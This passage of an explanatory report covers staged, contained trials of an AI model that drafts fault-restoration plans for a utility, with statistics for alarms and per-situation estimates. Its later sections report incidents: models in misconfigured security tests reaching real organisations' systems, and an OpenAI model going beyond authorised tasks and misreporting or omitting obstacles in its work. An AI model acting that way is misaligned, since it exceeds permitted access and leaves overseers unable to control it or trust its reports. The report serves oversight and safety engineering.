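| Shadow mode | Both components have passed their replay tests, and nothing from the trial can reach the control room or the switches | The share of dangerous drafts on live data | A dangerous draft among the 368, or live data unlike the replays |
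| Advice with human review | The shadow period was clean, and the fallback has worked in drills | How staff respond to drafts, and which mistakes they catch | Staff adopt a dangerous draft, or stop making their own plans first |
| Limited authority | An outside reviewer accepts the safety case for these conditions, and the alarm and the stop have worked in a drill | The record of the whole system in service | A dangerous plan takes effect, an alarm goes off, or the model changes |
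| Wider conditions | The company has separate evidence for each new condition | The same record for that condition | Any of the same events, which restores the old limits |

The company should fill in the last column before each stage begins, because people who have spent a year on a trial find it easy to explain away a bad result.

In shadow mode, the planner runs on live data, but its outputs have no effect. Control room staff still write the plans by hand, and an engineer later judges the planner's drafts. Collecting 368 live drafts takes about 11 months at 400 plans a year, and judging them takes about 123 hours at 20 minutes each.

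Replays could supply the same number far sooner, but archived records have often been cleaned up after the event. Someone may have corrected the crew record the next morning, so a replay would give the planner information that nobody had during the storm.

In shadow mode, the engineer's actions determine what the planner sees next. If the planner would have closed one switch first and the engineer closes another, every later draft starts from the network that the engineer produced, so the company never sees where the planner's first step would have led.

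In the third stage, an engineer writes her own plan before she opens the planner's draft, then compares the two. This takes more time than it saves, but it keeps her from simply accepting the draft. With limited authority, the draft becomes the working plan once it passes the checker and staff approve it. The company might allow this only in calm weather, with at most five faults and no hospital on the affected lines. The planner is still not connected to the switches.

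The company should widen the planner's operating conditions one at a time, much as the X-62A's test team flew defensive manoeuvres before attacks. If it starts using the planner in storms and doubles the permitted number of crews in the same month, it won't know which change caused a dangerous draft. The company could also give the planner limited authority on calm days while keeping it in shadow mode for severe storms, possibly for years. Only about 37 of the 368 live drafts would come from severe storms, and 37 clean drafts rule out only failure rates above about 8%.

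### Estimating each situation separately

A company that counts only the total may not notice where its evidence is thin. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing the operating conditions into situations and keeping a separate estimate for each. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. The method needs only two counts per situation, *r* successes and *s* failures:

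uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

estimated success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate is 50%. Both formulas use the standard neutral starting assumption, which an engineer can replace with a more cautious one.

Herd and colleagues tried this on a program that detects people in pictures taken from cars. Across all conditions, it found 65% of the 24,650 people in the test pictures, and the large sample makes that figure look precise. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22, which gave an estimate of 25% with an uncertainty of 0.08. Those 22 people are less than a thousandth of the data, so they hardly affect the overall figure.

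Herd and colleagues say performance in fog looks adequate but the data are too few, and recommend more testing or a restriction on use. "Adequate" seems generous, since a detector that really found 65% of people would do this badly less than once in 10,000 samples if the observations were independent. They may not be independent, because several of the 22 people could appear in the same picture.

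The utility's shadow trial might produce these invented results:

| Situation | Drafts | Dangerous | Estimated share of dangerous drafts | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other days, few crews | 300 | 0 | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Other days, many crews | 31 | 0 | 3% | 0.06 |
| Severe storm, few crews | 25 | 0 | 4% | 0.07 |
| Severe storm, many crews | 12 | 1 | 14% | 0.14 |
| All drafts | 368 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.01 |

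The planner has failed its test, which allowed no dangerous drafts, even though the total looks well below 1%. The rows also suggest where to look for the cause. The estimates in the two middle rows are high only because there are few drafts, so the company needs more data there before it blames the planner. A low average estimate, the kind used here, is weaker evidence than a low limit with 95% confidence. The estimate falls to 1% after only 98 clean drafts, while the limit needs about three times as many.

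Sometimes nobody knows which situation applied when the detector missed someone. If there was an 80% chance that it was raining, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy count and 0.2 to the dry one. Wrong labels do more damage than uncertain ones. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-day results into the foggy group, the foggy estimate rose, and even a small number of mislabelled results had a visible effect.

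The method also needs a lot of data. Six conditions with three values each produce 729 situations, which is more than the number of plans the utility makes in a year. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping situations, but this brings back some of the averaging they wanted to avoid. The estimates also don't cover situations that nobody defined.

### Two drives on Mars

In December 2025, NASA let an AI model plan a route for its Perseverance rover, and people reviewed the route before the rover moved. Nobody can steer the rover live, because a signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). For 28 years, human planners have drawn each rover's route in advance as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. A bad route can strand a rover permanently, as happened in 2009 when Spirit drove into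 soft ground and never got out.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Claude, an Anthropic AI model that can interpret both images and text, to choose waypoints. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model worked from high-resolution orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then laid out a continuous path with waypoints.

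Planning the rover's drive took more than one prompt. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the engineers first gathered data and experience from years of driving the rover and gave them to the model. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format designed for Mars rovers.

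The engineers ran those commands through a simulation that the rover's team uses every day. It modelled over 500,000 variables to check the rover's expected positions and predict hazards. Human drivers then reviewed the route and made minor changes. They divided the route more precisely where it passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because pictures from the ground, which Claude had not received, showed the ripples more clearly. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

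NASA JPL says Claude used the same images and data as human planners and created the route without their input. According to Anthropic, however, Claude did not have the ground pictures, and the drivers changed its route.

Taken alone, two clean drives are very weak evidence. By the usual calculation, they exclude only failure rates above 78%:

1 − 0.05^(1/2) = 0.78

A planner whose routes failed half the time would still have a one in four chance of two successful drives. NASA's confidence came instead from the simulation, the reviewers, and the rover's own navigation system, which steers around obstacles between waypoints. These safeguards made the trial reasonable, but they also make it hard to judge how good the model's routes were, because the rover never drove one without them.

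The reviewers were useful partly because they had pictures that the model lacked. The utility could give its reviewing engineer a similar advantage by having her telephone the crews before she compares plans. It should be cautious about assuming that the method will halve planning time. JPL's engineers made that estimate, which Anthropic reported, at a very early stage, and the utility would have to include its own reviewing time.

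### Containing the trial itself

A trial can cause harm even when its outputs are meant to have no effect. To replay a storm, the utility's testers fill a copy of the crew record with crews from that night. If someone has mistakenly connected the test program to the live record, the control room could lose track of a real crew.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that misconfigured tests of the company's models had reached three organisations' real systems. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the test environment noticed the misconfiguration at the time.

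Testers often switch off a model's usual safeguards to find out what the model alone can do. Anthropic concludes that this is safe only if the test environment contains the model properly, and that such environments increasingly need the same security as any other system the models run in. For the utility, containment might involve these steps:

1. The trial runs on its own computers with its own accounts, and the network blocks every outgoing connection that is not on a short list.
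2. Live data flows one way, from the control room to the trial.
3. Before the first draft, someone from outside the team tries to reach the live crew record, the switches and the internet from the trial computers. All of these attempts must fail.
4. Someone watches the logs while the trial runs and has the authority to stop it.
5. If a supplier provides part of the test environment, one named person is responsible for the connections between the two companies.

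The third step is the easiest to skip, because each company may believe the other has done it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has since blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

Isolation can make a test less realistic. This is a minor problem for the utility, because a one-way feed gives the planner all the live data it needs. It is a bigger problem when testing a model meant to use the internet, and the testers then have to decide how much added risk to accept for a more realistic test.

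### An alarm with a number

Once the system is in regular use, the company needs to notice if it gets worse. An engineer can judge every draft within a day or two, including those that the checker passed, and count the dangerous ones. The company drafts about 33 plans a month. If 1% of drafts are dangerous, the limit for the model, the chance of three or more in a month is

1 − 0.99³³ − 33 × 0.01 × 0.99³² − 528 × 0.01² × 0.99³¹ = 0.0044

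The subtracted terms are the chances of exactly zero, one and two dangerous drafts, and 528 is the number of ways to choose two drafts out of 33. A planner at its limit would set off this alarm slightly less than once in 200 months, so three dangerous drafts in one month are a good reason to think that something has changed.

The alarm is much slower to detect a moderate decline:

| True share of dangerous drafts | Average wait for a month with three or more | Average wait for a month with two or more |
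|---|---|---|
| 1% | 229 months | 23 months |
| 3% | 13 months | 4 months |
| 5% | 4 months | 2 months |
| 10% | 1.5 months | 1.2 months |

A planner that produces dangerous drafts at three times the allowed rate would run for 13 months on average before it triggered an alarm set at three dangerous drafts in a month. By then it would have produced about 13 dangerous drafts, and a checker that misses 2.5% of them would have had roughly a one in four chance of missing at least one. The company could start an investigation after two dangerous drafts in a month and return the planner to shadow mode after three.

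Dangerous drafts tend to cluster in storms, so the company should keep a separate count for its 40 severe-storm drafts a year. If 1% of those are dangerous, three or more dangerous drafts would occur in about one year in 130.

The company should stop using the planner as soon as one dangerous plan takes effect, because that plan got past every barrier and engineers have to find out how. One such event does not prove that the company has exceeded its limit of 1 in 4,000, since a system exactly at that limit would have a 9.5% chance of one in its first year.

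Other counts, such as how often the crew record turns out to be wrong, may give earlier warning but can be ambiguous. For example, if the checker rejects fewer drafts, the planner may have improved or the checker may have stopped working. The company should therefore regularly send the checker a few drafts known to be dangerous, with the route to the control room closed.

An alarm also needs a response that happens even when staff are busy. Fortune describes new monitoring at OpenAI designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and to pause the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. In a case OpenAI reported later in September 2026, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. At the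 utility, an automatic stop should block new drafts and leave staff to finish or undo the current step.

### When the model changes

Once the planner has been retrained or updated by its supplier, the 368 clean drafts no longer count as evidence about it. The evidence about the checker is also weaker, even though the checker's code has not changed, because the 146 dangerous drafts used to test it came from the old planner. The new planner may make mistakes that the checker's limits don't cover.

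The new version has to start again with replays and then run in shadow mode, while the old version stays in service. Both versions can receive the same live data, so an engineer can concentrate on the drafts that differ. The company also keeps the recorded storms and every dangerous draft it has found as test cases for later versions. But it must restart its counts. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method weights old and new observations equally, so outdated results can make an estimate too confident.

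Frequent updates can make the shadow trial impossible to finish. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, each version produces only about 200 live drafts, and 200 clean drafts rule out only error rates above 1.5%. Before it buys the planner, the utility should therefore get a contract that lets it keep a fixed version for several years and store the model file on its own computers. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the utility cannot be sure which version wrote last night's draft.

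Security patches are a harder case, because delaying them has its own risk. If a patch changes only the operating system, the company can replay its recorded storms and compare the planner's drafts from before and after the patch. Identical drafts are good evidence that the earlier results still apply, provided the planner has no deliberate randomness.

Changes outside the model, such as new sensors, a redrawn network map or a different procedure for clearing crews, can also invalidate evidence that nobody thought depended on them. Someone has to check each change against the claims in the safety case.

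### Reporting incidents so that practice can form

One company learns slowly about rare events. If ten companies with similar networks used the same planner and each just met the utility's limit, they would together produce about one dangerous plan a year, and a full report of it could help the other nine.

The 2026 test incidents show how this can work. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its records, and it found its three cases after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it added tests for such behaviour. Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them with new safeguards.

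Public registers help people find such events. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is an entry in one of them, but its short, AI-generated summary gives the cause only as a misconfiguration, which is too little detail for an engineer who wants to avoid the same failure. For the utility, a useful report would give the model version, the weather, the number of crews, what each barrier did, and how many plans the system had drafted without trouble. Readers need that last number to tell whether the system failed once in 50 plans or once in 50,000.

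The company should also report near misses, such as a dangerous draft that the checker passed and an engineer stopped. Many of these will involve somebody's mistake, and a crew leader who forgot to update the record will say so only if he expects help rather than punishment. Some details could help an attacker or embarrass a customer, so the company may have to share them privately with the supplier and other utilities first. Anthropic, for example, withheld most of its records to protect the organisations affected.

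### Deciding not to go further

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

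Mint reports that the model had become less likely to reduce its effort when a task was difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. With a single overall score, the improvement might have hidden the problem. The utility should therefore set a separate minimum score for each hazard, so that faster plans can't make up for dangerous ones.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most tests of whether it behaves as intended.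 However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. Because the report compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, it does not show how much the delay improved matters.

The utility could have several grounds for stopping, even if no dangerous plan has ever taken effect:

- Engineers who judge drafts separately keep disagreeing about which ones are dangerous, so none of the counts mean much.
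- Drills show that wrong crew records would cause more than one dangerous plan in 8,000, the share of the limit set aside for them.
- The supplier will support each version for only two years, while 368 live drafts from severe storms would take more than nine.
- Staff need as long to review a draft properly as to write a plan themselves.

When deciding whether to stop, the company should weigh any hours the planner would have saved in a storm against the risk that stopping avoids. It should not count the money it has already spent, and the manager who promised the board a working system by winter should not make the decision.

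An unreleased model can still do harm. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risks. If the utility rejects its planner but leaves it running in shadow mode, an overworked engineer may start using its drafts on a bad night, without the checker or a colleague's review. The utility should remove her access to the drafts or restrict the planner to the calm-day work that the evidence supports.
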